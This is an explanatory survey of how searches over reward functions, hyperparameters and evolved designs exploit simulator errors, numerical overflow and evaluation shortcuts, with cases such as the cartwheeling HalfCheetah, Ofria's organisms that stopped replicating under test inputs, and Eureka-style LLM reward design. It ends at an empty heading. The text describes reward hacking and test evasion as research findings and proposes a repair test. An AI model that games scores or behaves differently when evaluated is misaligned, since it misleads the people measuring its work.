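# How searches over reward and loss functions exploit simulators and evaluation shortcuts

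## Two nested loops and three kinds of exploit

A training objective is the number that a machine learning system adjusts itself to raise or lower. In supervised learning, where a system learns from worked examples, it is usually a loss function, which measures how far the system's outputs are from the correct ones. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by acting, it is a reward function. People normally write these objectives by hand, but a program can also search for them. It proposes many objectives, trains a learner on each, measures how well each learner does the task, and keeps the objectives that led to the best results. Sometimes the winning score comes from an error in simulated physics, a quirk of computer arithmetic or a gap in the scoring, and the learner does the task no better. Few cases are documented, and in each it matters what the search was varying. The clearest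 case of a broken simulator, in which a simulated cheetah rolled instead of running, came from a search over an algorithm's settings, not its reward.

At each step of reinforcement learning, the learner, or agent, observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), picks an action (how hard to drive each motor) and receives a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Training can take millions of steps, so most of it happens in a simulator, a program that calculates the next state from the current state and the action. If the task involves moving bodies, a physics engine does that calculation.

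### The two loops

The inner loop is ordinary training of one learner on one objective. The outer loop proposes objectives, runs the inner loop on each, and ranks them by an outer score, usually the trained learner's measured performance on the task. Researchers have long run the outer loop themselves. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares systems that use language models to write reward code, describes the cycle as proposing a reward, training a policy, evaluating its behaviour and revising the reward, and mentions its joking name, "graduate student descent".

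Ferreira, Nierhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Synthetic Environments and Reward Networks for Reinforcement Learning*, put the arrangement into a formula:

$$\psi^* = \arg\max_{\psi}\; F(\theta^*(\psi);\, \mathcal{E}_{real})$$

$\psi$ (psi) stands for the parameters of the objective, such as the weights in a reward function, and $\theta^*(\psi)$ is the policy produced by training on that objective. $\mathcal{E}_{real}$ is the real task, and $F$ is the policy's expected total reward on that task. The outer loop searches for $\psi^*$, the objective whose trained policy scores highest. In their version, the outer loop adds random noise to $\psi$ to make a batch of variants and trains a fresh agent on each one. It then freezes each agent, tests it on the real task for ten episodes, and shifts $\psi$ towards the variants that scored well.

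Two details of the formula matter for exploits. First, the "real" task is just the one the designer cares about; in these experiments it is itself a simulation, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and has any errors the simulator has. Second, the outer loop can only estimate $F$ from a limited number of test runs.

Papers also differ on what the inner loop returns. Ferreira and colleagues define $\theta^*(\psi)$ as the best possible policy for the objective $\psi$. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) instead uses whatever policy the training algorithm returns, good or bad. The second definition is more useful because if training always found the best possible policy, a designer could train directly on the real task's own reward and no other reward could do better.

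### Why another reward can serve the designer better

The designer's measure of success is often a poor training signal. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes the typical case, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. This gives a learner almost no guidance, so practitioners replace it with a denser reward.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) turned this into a general problem, now known as the optimal reward problem. The paper separates fitness, which is the designer's score for the learner's whole lifetime, from reward, which is the signal the learner learns from. Reinforcement learning normally treats the two as one. Given a learner, a set of possible reward functions and a range of environments, the optimal reward is the one that leads that learner to the highest expected fitness. This is the two-level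 formula with $\psi$ ranging over rewards.

In the first experiment, an agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating adds to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. The search tried 3,240 reward functions. Every one that beat the best food-only reward also penalised thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties worked. Rewards that made drinking too attractive left the agent with plenty of water but too little food.

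A later foraging experiment, which Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, report, is starker. A simulated bird lives in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one of them, and the bird cannot see it until it stands on the same square. Once the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The learner plans with a model of the world that it builds from experience, and the model wrongly assumes that the current observation contains everything relevant. Over lifetimes of 10,000 steps, averaged across 200 sampled environments, the results were:

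| Reward used in training | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only (the designer's goal) | 1.1 |
| None (random behaviour) | 60.5 |
| Best reward found by the search | 408.7 |

Training on exactly what the designer wanted did far worse than acting at random. The faulty model predicted food in places where the bird had found it before, and the bird got stuck. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and actions the bird had not taken recently at 0.989, which made it sweep the corridors systematically for its whole life.

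The best reward can contradict the designer's preferences. In *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) describes a world in which a fish is worth 1.0 and a worm, usable as bait, is worth 0.04. Eating worms is easy, but to fish, the agent must carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which takes about 12,000 steps to learn. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward is positive for eating worms and negative for eating fish, because the agent could learn to fish but would have too little time to benefit from it. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward is negative for eating worms and positive for eating fish.

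All of this depends on the learner being limited. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied how many steps ahead a foraging agent could plan. With no planning, the agent acted at random and no reward helped. With eight or more steps, it could always plan its way to the food, and the designer's reward was already the best. Between these depths, a searched reward helped, in some cases about as much as two extra steps of planning.

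Potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, looks safer. It adds to the reward only terms of the form $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, where $\Phi$ assigns a value to each state, $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after a step, and $\gamma$ is a discount on later reward. These terms provably leave the best policy unchanged. But Singh and colleagues argue that this guarantee is of little use to a learner that will never reach the best policy. The foraging bird needed a reward that changed its behaviour permanently. So there are good reasons to search a wide space of rewards, including ones that look nothing like the goal.

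Sorg states that the optimal reward does at least as well as the designer's own reward, as long as the designer's reward is among the candidates. This guarantee applies only to the score that defines the optimum, so if a broken simulator or a careless test inflates that score, the optimal reward is the candidate with the highest inflated score.

### Three kinds of exploit

An exploit is a way of raising the outer score that does not improve performance on the task the designer intended, or makes it worse. The examples below are invented to keep the mechanisms simple.

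A physics-engine error occurs when the simulator computes motion that differs from the physics it is meant to imitate. For example, suppose the outer score is the distance a simulated walker covers, and the engine pushes a foot out of the floor with more energy than the foot brought in. If one candidate reward function rewards hard contact with the ground, the walker trained on it learns to stamp, the engine throws it forward, and that candidate gets the highest outer score.

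A numerical artifact is a result that comes from finite step sizes, rounding, overflow or undefined values in the computation. Suppose the outer score is distance minus energy used, and the program stores the energy as a signed 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. A larger total can wrap round to a negative number. A candidate whose learner thrashes wildly can then register negative energy use, which raises its score when subtracted. Most artifacts are harmless. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) reports a search over rewards in which rounding made one episode exceed the theoretical maximum of its reward by about three billionths, without consequence. Some numerical artifacts are also physics-engine errors, as when a body passes through a wall because the time step is too long.

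An evaluation shortcut is a regularity in how the outer loop scores its candidates, or a step it takes to save computation. Suppose every test uses the same ten mazes, and the exit is always to the right. A candidate reward that gives points for turning right gets a perfect score but is useless in a maze whose exit is to the left. Steps to save computation are hard to avoid because each score requires a full training run. Jaswal and colleagues train three learners per candidate, each from a different random seed (the number that starts a random number generator). On their grid tasks, they first give each candidate a short trial run and drop it if the success rate stays below a threshold of 1 to 5%. This is sensible, but it favours rewards that produce early success over those that lead to better performance after full training.

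### Where the flaw enters

Reports of searches that went wrong often run together three situations that call for different remedies.

Sometimes the inner learner finds the flaw. The candidate objective may be as simple as a reward for speed, but during training the learner happens to find the bouncing foot, and the outer loop keeps the objective because it scored well. Nothing in the objective refers to the flaw, and the same objective might well train a good walker in a repaired simulator. The rolling cheetah is an example of this, except that the outer search was over algorithm settings instead of objectives.

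In other cases the objective is fitted to a flaw in the scoring, like the reward for turning right. Ferreira and colleagues found a mild version. When they kept the agent's settings (its learning rate, network size and so on) fixed during the search, the resulting environments were poor at training agents with other settings, which they attribute to overfitting. Booth and colleagues observed human experts designing rewards by trial and error and also found overfitted reward functions.

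Searches over programs provide blunter examples. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search over agent harnesses, the code that surrounds a language model and directs its work. The search repeatedly produced harnesses that hard-coded the distribution of crashes in the scoring examples. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a user of AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, described a solution that defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. Neither search was over objectives, so these examples show only that selection by score can favour such candidates.

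An exploit can also appear after a search that worked properly. During the search, learners trained on the selected objective learned the task, so its outer score was not inflated. Then a new learner, in an environment with an extra option, finds a way to collect the reward without doing the task. Metoyer produced this deliberately by adding an action that was absent during the search.

### The repair test

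Researchers can test whether a gain is real or exploited by repairing the flaw, or measuring the task another way, and checking whether the gain remains. The gain is the advantage of a learner trained on the selected objective over one trained on the designer's own, so both learners need to be measured again.

If the simulator can be repaired, two tests are worth running. The first runs the already trained policy in the repaired simulator. If the policy loses its advantage, it was relying on the flaw. The second trains a new learner on the same objective, using the repaired simulator from the start. If the advantage returns, the objective was sound and only the first policy depended on the flaw. If it doesn't, the search probably selected the objective because of the flaw.

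Often nobody knows what to repair, so researchers have to rely on a second measurement, such as a fresh set of test problems, a different simulator or a human judgement. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* used a second reward, based on human preferences, to expose a robot policy that the benchmark had scored highly. A second measurement can also support a gain. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) searched for rewards for training a small language model on GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems. The outer loop scored candidates on one set of problems, and the researchers measured the result on another that they never used in training. The searched reward reached 79.2% on the second set, compared with 75.8% for a reward that depended only on the final outcome. This rules out a reward fitted to the particular scoring problems, but not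 one that exploits a flaw common to both sets.

A longer search does not remove the need for the test. *SpecBench* (2026), which measures reward hacking by coding agents, tracked it at each step of a search over programs. The hacking did not go away with more steps, and the most severe cases often got worse.

A drop on re-measurement does not prove an exploit either, because the top scorer in any noisy comparison has probably been lucky and tends to score lower the second time. This effect is called the winner's curse. When Metoyer re-scored the three best rewards from one search method on new random seeds, all three scores fell by between 0.10 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Metoyer considers this consistent with the winner's curse, but adds that the change of seeds could also explain it. Calling something an exploit requires identifying a mechanism, such as the bouncing foot, the wrapped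 integer or the ten mazes, as well as a drop in score.

The test also misses any objective that a later learner will exploit, because the objective's gain during the search was real. To find that weakness, someone has to think of the exploit, build it into the environment and train again.

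## Physics-engine errors found by evolution and by automatic tuning

Long before anyone used a search to choose rewards, researchers who evolved simulated animals found that some of their best scorers depended on simulator errors. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for first-hand accounts of such cases on the field's mailing lists, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. They picked the most striking ones, so the collection cannot show how often such cases occur, although they describe them as common knowledge among experienced researchers.

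An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate designs and scores each one with a fitness function. It copies the high scorers, makes random changes to the copies, and repeats this for many generations.

### Creatures that gained energy from errors

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving the joints. For the swimming experiments, the simulator at first calculated motion with Euler's method, the simplest way of turning accelerations into movement. If $h$ is the length of a time step, and $x$, $v$ and $a$ are position, velocity and acceleration, the method is:

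$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h\,v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n + h\,a_n$$

This treats velocity and acceleration as constant during each step. That is nearly true of a body in slow, smooth motion, but not of one that reverses direction many times a second. A weight on a frictionless spring shows the consequence. Its acceleration is $-\omega^2 x$, where $\omega$ is $2\pi$ times the number of swings per second, and its energy $E$ should never change. Under Euler's method, the energy grows at every step:

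$$E_{n+1} = (1 + h^2\omega^2)\,E_n$$

With a time step of 0.01 seconds, the energy of a weight that swings once a second increases by about 48% in one second. A weight that swings five times a second ends that second with about 12,000 times its starting energy.

Water resistance slows the energy gain in a simulated swimmer, but integration errors can still add energy. Lehman and colleagues recount that some of Sims's creatures twitched small body parts very quickly, and the energy created by these errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The jumping experiments had a different bug, in the collision code. A creature that knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way shot into the air. Sims fixed both bugs, and later populations evolved ways of moving that obeyed the simulated laws of physics. The finished simulator used a more accurate integrator,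 which estimates its own error and shortens the time step when the error grows.

Nick Cheney and colleagues later evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computation, their simulator used the number of cells to estimate a robot's stability and set the time step, with longer, less precise steps for robots with fewer cells. Over the generations, the robots shrank to a handful of cells. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the engine checked for contact. The engine then pushed the cells upwards to correct the overlap, which added energy. Repeated corrections made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor. To prevent this, the researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size and changed the rule for the time step.

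Cheney's case is more instructive than Sims's for anyone designing an outer loop, because evolution could make the physics worse. Euler's method was equally crude for all of Sims's swimmers, but in Cheney's simulator, a shortcut meant to save computation made the accuracy of the simulation depend on each soft robot's body.

In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on them. A good landing puts little force on the aircraft and its pilot. Feldt expected the problem to take many generations, but solutions with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. They braked so violently that the number representing the force became too large to store and rolled over to zero, so the fitness function recorded a landing with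 no force.

Evolved creatures do not always benefit from such errors. In 1999 and early 2000, Tim Taylor and Colm Massey rebuilt Sims's system with a commercial physics engine, MathEngine, and a time step of 0.05 seconds. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* reports that they tried to limit the forces on the joints, but creatures still evolved whose movements the engine could not resolve at that step size. Numerical errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey stopped simulating any creature that triggered too many of the engine's instability warnings, and they also checked for extreme speeds. A shorter step would have made the simulation more stable but slower, and a run of 300 creatures over 50 to 100 generations already took four to eight hours on a PC. The other engines they tried also had weaknesses, which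 they thought evolution would almost inevitably run into.

In all these experiments, evolution varied bodies, controllers or braking software while the fitness function stayed fixed, and no learner trained on a candidate objective. The anecdotes therefore show that designs using a simulator error spread when the error raises the score and a small design change is enough to exploit it. They do not show what happens when a search can also change a learner's objective.

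### Learners that relied on a fixed order

One anecdote in the collection comes closer because its candidates were themselves learners. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune were studying why neural networks forget old tasks when they learn new ones. They evolved networks whose connections could change during their lifetimes. Each network met a series of objects, chose whether to eat them, and received a reward for food or a punishment for poison. The researchers randomly reassigned which objects were poisonous in every generation, so each network had to learn the answers instead of inheriting them.

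The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. They could not tell one object from another, yet they ate the food and left the poison, because the two were always presented alternately. A network could succeed by responding to its most recent reward, refusing the next object after food and eating the next one after poison. This no longer worked once the researchers randomised the order.

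In this experiment, evolution was the outer loop and learning within a lifetime was the inner loop. The fixed order was an evaluation shortcut, and the outer loop selected networks that had learned to exploit it instead of acquiring a general ability to learn. The researchers had foreseen that networks could inherit the answers and prevented this by randomising which objects were edible, but they had not thought of the order. Because the rewards for food and poison stayed the same throughout, this is evidence about a search over learners, not one over objectives.

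Charles Ofria had a similar problem with digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. He wanted to study how they cope with high mutation rates, without them also evolving to replicate faster. The system therefore tested every mutant in isolation and eliminated any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received those inputs.

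Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the organisms' normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. The test relied on a single brief sample of behaviour, so an organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing and could then replicate faster outside the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each family line and removing, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

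### Later cases from reinforcement learning

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a sequel with 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented. Most of the simulator cases now come from reinforcement learning instead of evolution. The sequel also sorts exploits by whether the designers' mistake was in the reward or the environment. Designers need to fix a flawed reward by changing what they reward, and a flawed environment by repairing it or enforcing a rule they had assumed. Dharna, Lu and colleagues admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task.

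Baker and colleagues trained teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in the physics engine MuJoCo, in a space with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders learned to exploit an engine error by pushing a ramp into a corner at a precise angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could no longer use it. The seekers exploited a design oversight. They learned to stand on a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the designers had let agents apply a force to themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. The engine computed the effects of that force correctly, so a more accurate engine would not have stopped the surfing.

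The anecdote closest to a search over objectives concerns PAIRED, a method that trains a program to generate environments for two learners. The program earns a reward when one learner, the antagonist, does much better than the other, the protagonist. This is meant to produce environments that are solvable, because the antagonist can solve them, but that the protagonist can still learn from. Dennis and colleagues tried this on a simulated robot, where the program chose forces that disturbed the robot's movements. The program seemed to distinguish between the two learners. It applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist and made the task easier for the antagonist, which widened the gap between them without producing useful training.

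The researchers never fully established how the program distinguished the learners. The learners may have begun to visit different states, so that the robot's current state revealed which one was in control. The program exploited the scoring rather than the physics, because the gap measured a useful level of difficulty only if both learners faced the same difficulty. Unlike the outer loop in the two-level formula, PAIRED scores environments by this gap rather than by how well a trained learner does on a separate task.

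Klissarov and colleagues trained agents to play NetHack, a dungeon game, using a reward built from a language model's judgements of progress. One test was to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The agents succeeded 40% of the time, far more than expected, without leaving the first level. They hunted for a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which made them hallucinate. The game then displayed every monster as a randomly changing one, and the test counted a success whenever an apparent Oracle stood next to the agent. Agents trained by earlier methods had not found this flaw. The researchers suspected that the new reward led to deeper exploration and so to rarer parts of the game. The study did not search over rewards, but a search that ranked them by success rate would have ranked this one highly.

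### Tuning an agent that plans

The rolling cheetah comes from *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021). Hyperparameters are the settings of a learning algorithm that its user normally fixes before training, such as how large a correction it makes after each error. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether automatic search could choose these settings better than experts.

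They tuned PETS (Probabilistic Ensembles with Trajectory Sampling), an algorithm that learns to predict its environment and plans with the predictions. PETS starts by recording one trial of random actions, then trains several neural networks to predict the next state from the current state and action. Each network predicts a range of outcomes, and disagreement among the networks shows where PETS lacks experience. Together, the networks form the dynamics model.

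In the next trial, PETS uses this model to choose every action. A planner generates several hundred action sequences, runs them through the model and adds up the predicted rewards for each. It keeps the best sequences, generates new ones similar to them, and repeats this for a few rounds. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, observes the new state and plans again. After the trial, PETS adds the new data to its records and retrains the model. Each agent on the locomotion tasks had 300 trials of 1,000 steps.

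Zhang and colleagues divided the settings into those for training the model and those for the planner. They tuned one group at a time and left the other at the values that PETS's creators had chosen by hand. For the locomotion tasks, the search covered these ranges:

| Group | Setting | Hand-tuned value | Range searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.04 |
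| Model training | Weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) | 0.000075 | 0.0000001 to 0.1 |
| Model training | Passes through the data per trial | 5 | 3 to 20 |
| Planner | Rounds of planning | 5 | 3 to 8 |
| Planner | Action sequences per round | 500 | 200 to 700 |
| Planner | Fraction of sequences kept | 0.1 | 0.04 to 0.5 |
| Planner | Weight given to the previous round | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.2 |
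| Planner | Steps planned ahead | 30 | 5 to 60 |

The reward is not in the table because nobody searched over it. On the cheetah task, it was based on forward speed in every trial.

A planner that uses a learned model can exploit the model's mistakes. Dharna and colleagues retell a case in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game Doom. The agent learned to move in a way that stopped the imitation monsters from shooting fireballs, which did not work in the real game. PETS is partly protected from this because it runs every trial in the actual simulator, where a plan that relies on a mistake in the model fails and the failure becomes training data. This does not protect against mistakes in the simulator itself, because a plan that relies on one succeeds and the model learns to predict that success.

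### The outer score and the four searches

The outer score was an agent's return, or total reward in a trial, averaged over its three most recent trials to reduce the effect of luck. Zhang and colleagues used returns rather than the accuracy of the dynamics model because earlier research had found that accuracy only weakly predicted returns. Their own experiment with 40 cheetah agents, which differed only in how far ahead they planned, shows why. The worst agents' models fitted those agents' recent experience better than the best agents' models fitted theirs, because the worst agents kept falling over and their models had become good at predicting falls.

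They compared four search methods, giving the first three nearly equal budgets of about 12,000 trials on each locomotion task:

- Random search drew 40 combinations of settings at random and trained an agent with each for all 300 trials.
- Hyperband also drew combinations at random, but it started many of them on short runs, the shortest lasting 33 trials, and repeatedly continued only about the best third.
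- Population-based training trained a group of agents side by side and changed their settings along the way. Every five trials, it replaced the worst 20% with copies of agents from the top 20%. It then altered the settings of each copy, usually by a small amount, and continued training.
- Population-based training with backtracking did the same, but also kept a store of the best agents from any earlier point in the search. At intervals it replaced poor current agents with agents from the store.

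Random search and Hyperband produce one fixed combination of settings, while population-based training produces a schedule, such as a learning rate that falls as training continues. Population-based training also mixes the two loops, because the outer loop selects among agents that are still learning. The researchers had reason to expect schedules to help, because agents that planned only a few steps ahead did well for the first ten trials but never learned the faster gaits. For the same reason, how settings ranked after a short run often didn't predict well how they ranked after a long one.

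### The cartwheeling cheetah

In HalfCheetah, a standard MuJoCo task, a flat, two-legged figure moves in a vertical plane and must run to the right as fast as possible. Zhang and colleagues expected the agents to learn to move right, then walk, then run. Some of the tuned agents instead learned to cartwheel continuously, which was much faster than running. *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (Lambert, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a later article for a general audience, explains that an agent could turn a stumble into a cartwheel and then chain cartwheels to build up speed.

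When population-based training tuned the model-training settings, its five best agents averaged returns of around 50,000. When random search and backtracking tuned the planner, most of their agents scored about 10,000. If the reward measures speed in metres per second, these returns correspond to average speeds of roughly 50 and 10 metres per second over 1,000 steps.

Zhang and colleagues then trained new agents with the selected settings. On the one task where agents found a completely different way to move, final returns were about ten times those of agents with hand-tuned settings. The improvement was between 1.5 and 2 times on Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, and generally smaller on the remaining tasks, so the tenfold figure is a poor measure of what tuning usually achieves.

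Some cheetahs went so fast that the simulation failed. MuJoCo logged a warning of a "Nan, Inf or huge value" in an acceleration, meaning the number was undefined, infinite or implausibly large. Those runs stopped with an overflow error. The researchers stopped plotting a search's curve once a third of its agents had failed this way. The same failure occurred when they tuned all the settings together.

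The cartwheel and the overflow are separate problems. The simulated physics permitted the cartwheel. The agent moved its joints in the ordinary way, and the reward did not require it to stay upright. The cartwheel counts as an exploit if the designer wanted a running cheetah, because the outer score had stopped measuring that, but it was a good solution if the designer wanted speed by any means. The overflow, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an error that lets the forward speed rise to infinity, is a bug in either case because no real body could do that.

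It is less clear how much of the 50,000 came from each. A body moving at 50 metres per second travels half a metre in a hundredth of a second, and a simulator that advances in fixed steps may miscalculate ground contact at that speed. Some of the cheetah's speed could therefore have come from contact errors like those that moved Cheney's soft robots. Applying the repair test by running the same policies with a much shorter time step would help settle this, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so.

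They presented the result as a success, describing an agent so good that it "breaks down" the simulator. In the later article, Nathan Lambert and colleagues treat it partly as a sign that algorithms had outgrown the benchmark. Researchers had used MuJoCo scores as a substitute for real-world performance, which left the field open to gaming. Lambert went further in his newsletter, Interconnects. *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* discusses the cheetah as simulator exploitation and notes that it is now on DeepMind's list of specification gaming, meaning behaviour that meets the letter of a task but not its intent. *OpenAI's o3* describes it as over-optimisation, which happens when an optimiser is stronger than the environment or reward it learns from. The later reading fits the evidence better, because tuning raised the return but a higher return no longer meant better running.

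### Why backtracking missed the gait

When the searches tuned the planner, population-based training found the rolling gait in a few agents, but the version with backtracking did not. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how backtracking replaces agents. A stumbling cheetah scores worse than one that runs well, so backtracking tended to replace it with a good runner from its store. Because a cheetah has to fall over before it can learn to roll, this kept removing agents that might have discovered the faster gait.

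Ordinary population-based training also removes poor performers, but it compares them only with agents at the same stage of training. Backtracking also compares them with the best agents so far, which makes it greedier. In this experiment, the whole population reliably learned to run fast with backtracking. The method did worse on the outer score but was better for a designer who wanted a running cheetah. That benefit was accidental, because backtracking would just as readily have removed agents on their way to a legitimate improvement if it first required a drop in score.

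Copying probably helped the gait spread once an agent had found it. Population-based training copies an agent's neural networks and settings, and Zhang and colleagues also copied its recorded experience, so an agent that had never rolled could receive a model trained on rolling, along with the data. When the researchers stopped copying the data, the average score of the top five cheetahs fell by 25% in the planner search and by 75% in the model-training search. They suggest that copying good trajectories helped population-based training reach such high returns, but they did not test whether the lost score came from rolling.

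### Poor transfer to new runs

The tuned schedules often did not work as well when reused. Zhang and colleagues took the best schedule or fixed settings from each search and trained new agents with five random seeds. On HalfCheetah, population-based training had done better than random search and Hyperband during the search, whether it was tuning the planner or the model, but in the new runs the fixed settings from random search and Hyperband did better than the schedules. On Hopper, the schedules still did better. The fixed settings held up better across repeated runs of the same task but did not transfer well between tasks.

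The researchers suggest that one reason is that the new agents began from different random starting points. A schedule also involves many more choices than a fixed combination, and each can end up fitted to one particular run. Another likely reason is that the winning agent in a population has inherited networks and data from other agents, while a new agent that follows the same schedule has to learn everything from scratch. If the winner's score depended on a chance discovery, the settings in force at that moment may do little for an agent that never makes the same discovery.

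Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond PETS. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that the best settings can depend strongly on the random seeds used for tuning, so a search can overfit to those seeds. They recommend tuning on one set of seeds and testing on another.

However, rerunning with new seeds does not fix errors in the simulator. Most of the settings that Zhang and colleagues selected still beat the hand-tuned ones in the new runs, and some of those runs on HalfCheetah ended in the same overflow.

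## Reward functions written and evolved by language models

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) fixed the learning algorithm and its settings, and had a language model write and revise the reward as a short computer program. The search that produced the cartwheeling cheetah had instead varied the learner's settings and kept the reward fixed. Many later systems are variations on Eureka, and several groups have since checked whether the high-scoring policies do what their designers wanted.

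### Eureka's loop

One run of the search goes as follows:

1. Eureka gives the language model a short description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, without any reward. A script first cuts the code down to the parts that define the robot's state and actions, which keeps the simulator's internals out of the prompt.
2. The model writes 16 reward programs independently. Some crash, but at least one of the first 16 ran in every environment that Ma and colleagues tried. Each program returns a total and its components. For a robot hand that must turn an object, the components might be a reward for matching the target orientation, a reward for keeping the fingertips close and a penalty for spinning the object too fast.
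3. Eureka trains a policy on each working program in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of a robot in parallel on graphics processors.
4. A task metric, which people supply, scores every trained policy. This is the outer score. On 20 of the 29 tasks, all of them for a pair of robot hands, it records only success or failure.
5. Eureka adds the highest-scoring reward to the next prompt, with a summary of how its components and the task metric changed during training. The model then writes 16 revisions, which may alter a weight, replace a formula or add a component.

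For each task, Ma and colleagues ran this five-round search five times, producing up to 400 candidate rewards. The rewards GPT-4 wrote beat the benchmarks' expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Those figures are now dated, but later systems kept the loop. In *When the World Is the Test Suite*, a survey of programs that language models write for robots, Li, Luo and colleagues (2026) note that removing the training summary lowered Eureka's average score on the Isaac Gym tasks by 28.6%.

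Eureka ranks candidate rewards by the task metric and ignores each reward's own total. This guards against a common failure, in which a reward function rewards a hand for hovering near an object and can produce a large total without the hand ever picking anything up. The metric does not guard against a policy that succeeds in an unwanted way or through a simulator error, because it counts both as successes. Ma and colleagues trained five new policies on each final reward, which guards against a lucky training run, but they scored those policies with the same metric, so any flaw in it remained.

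### What later systems changed

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* introduces a benchmark called BIRD, which reimplements 14 methods in one framework. Some change how the search stores candidates. REvolve keeps several separate populations instead of a single best candidate, and RF-Agent builds a search tree. CARD saves computation by training on one reward per round and skipping any reward that fails to rank stored successful runs above failed ones. Other methods change the outer score, replacing the benchmark's metric with a model's evaluation of images or video of the robot.

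The BIRD team compared six published methods on up to 21 tasks, using Claude Opus 5 to write the rewards. All the methods except CARD had nearly equal training budgets. REvolve did best on three of the four groups of tasks, but most of the methods performed about equally well. Only four of 30 individual design choices clearly helped, one of which was using task success as the score. In one example run, Eureka wrote eight rewards for a button-pressing task, and the resulting policies succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time, so the result depended heavily on which reward was selected.

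The team also measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, which comes with the benchmark and is hidden from the language model. The measure ignores differences that cannot affect which policy is best. On a set of tabletop tasks, most methods' rewards were about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Further rounds did not bring them closer. Across 40 combinations of method and task, the distance fell significantly in one and rose significantly in ten. Distance from the reference also had almost no correlation with the benchmark score. The search therefore found rewards that trained the learner well but did not converge on the benchmark designer's own reward, as the optimal reward problem would suggest. This means the outcome depends on the score used to select rewards.

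Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *EvoNav*, tried to make that score cheaper. Their system designs rewards for a robot that crosses a crowded square, and it has three stages:

- In the first, no policy is involved. The system takes stored recordings of robots moving through crowds and checks whether each candidate reward ranks them in the same order as a simple rule, which puts success first, then progress, then avoiding collisions.
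- The next stage trains a small policy for 8,000 steps on each candidate, and the language model revises the rewards in light of the results.
- Only the last stage trains full policies, for 10 million steps each.

With randomised pedestrians, the final reward raised the success rate from 89.35% with a hand-designed reward to 93.22%, and cut collisions from 7.88% to 4.47%. But the robot also spent more of its time in places that people were about to occupy, and Zhao and colleagues' measure of this intrusion rose from 4.18 to 7.71. The rewards that Eureka and CARD produced for the same task had similar intrusion scores, 7.26 and 7.20. CARD's reward had a higher success rate than the hand-designed one, at 91.35%, but Eureka's had a lower one, at 86.71%. The ranking rule in EvoNav's first stage does not include intrusion. The simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, so it cannot learn the worse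 exploit of pushing through and relying on people to move aside.

The low-compute stages could introduce new exploits if they favoured rewards that only look good early. Zhao and colleagues argue that this does not happen, because the candidates' performance had a similar distribution at each stage. This is weak evidence, since individual candidates could still have changed rank between stages.

In *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) had language models devise the performance metric as well as the reward. A person no longer has to define success, but the metric is also no longer an independent check, because a model that misunderstands the task can put the same mistake into both. They found that the average candidate fails, so a user has to run the search many times and keep the best result, which raises the chance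 of keeping a bad candidate that a flawed metric scores highly.

### High scores for the wrong behaviour

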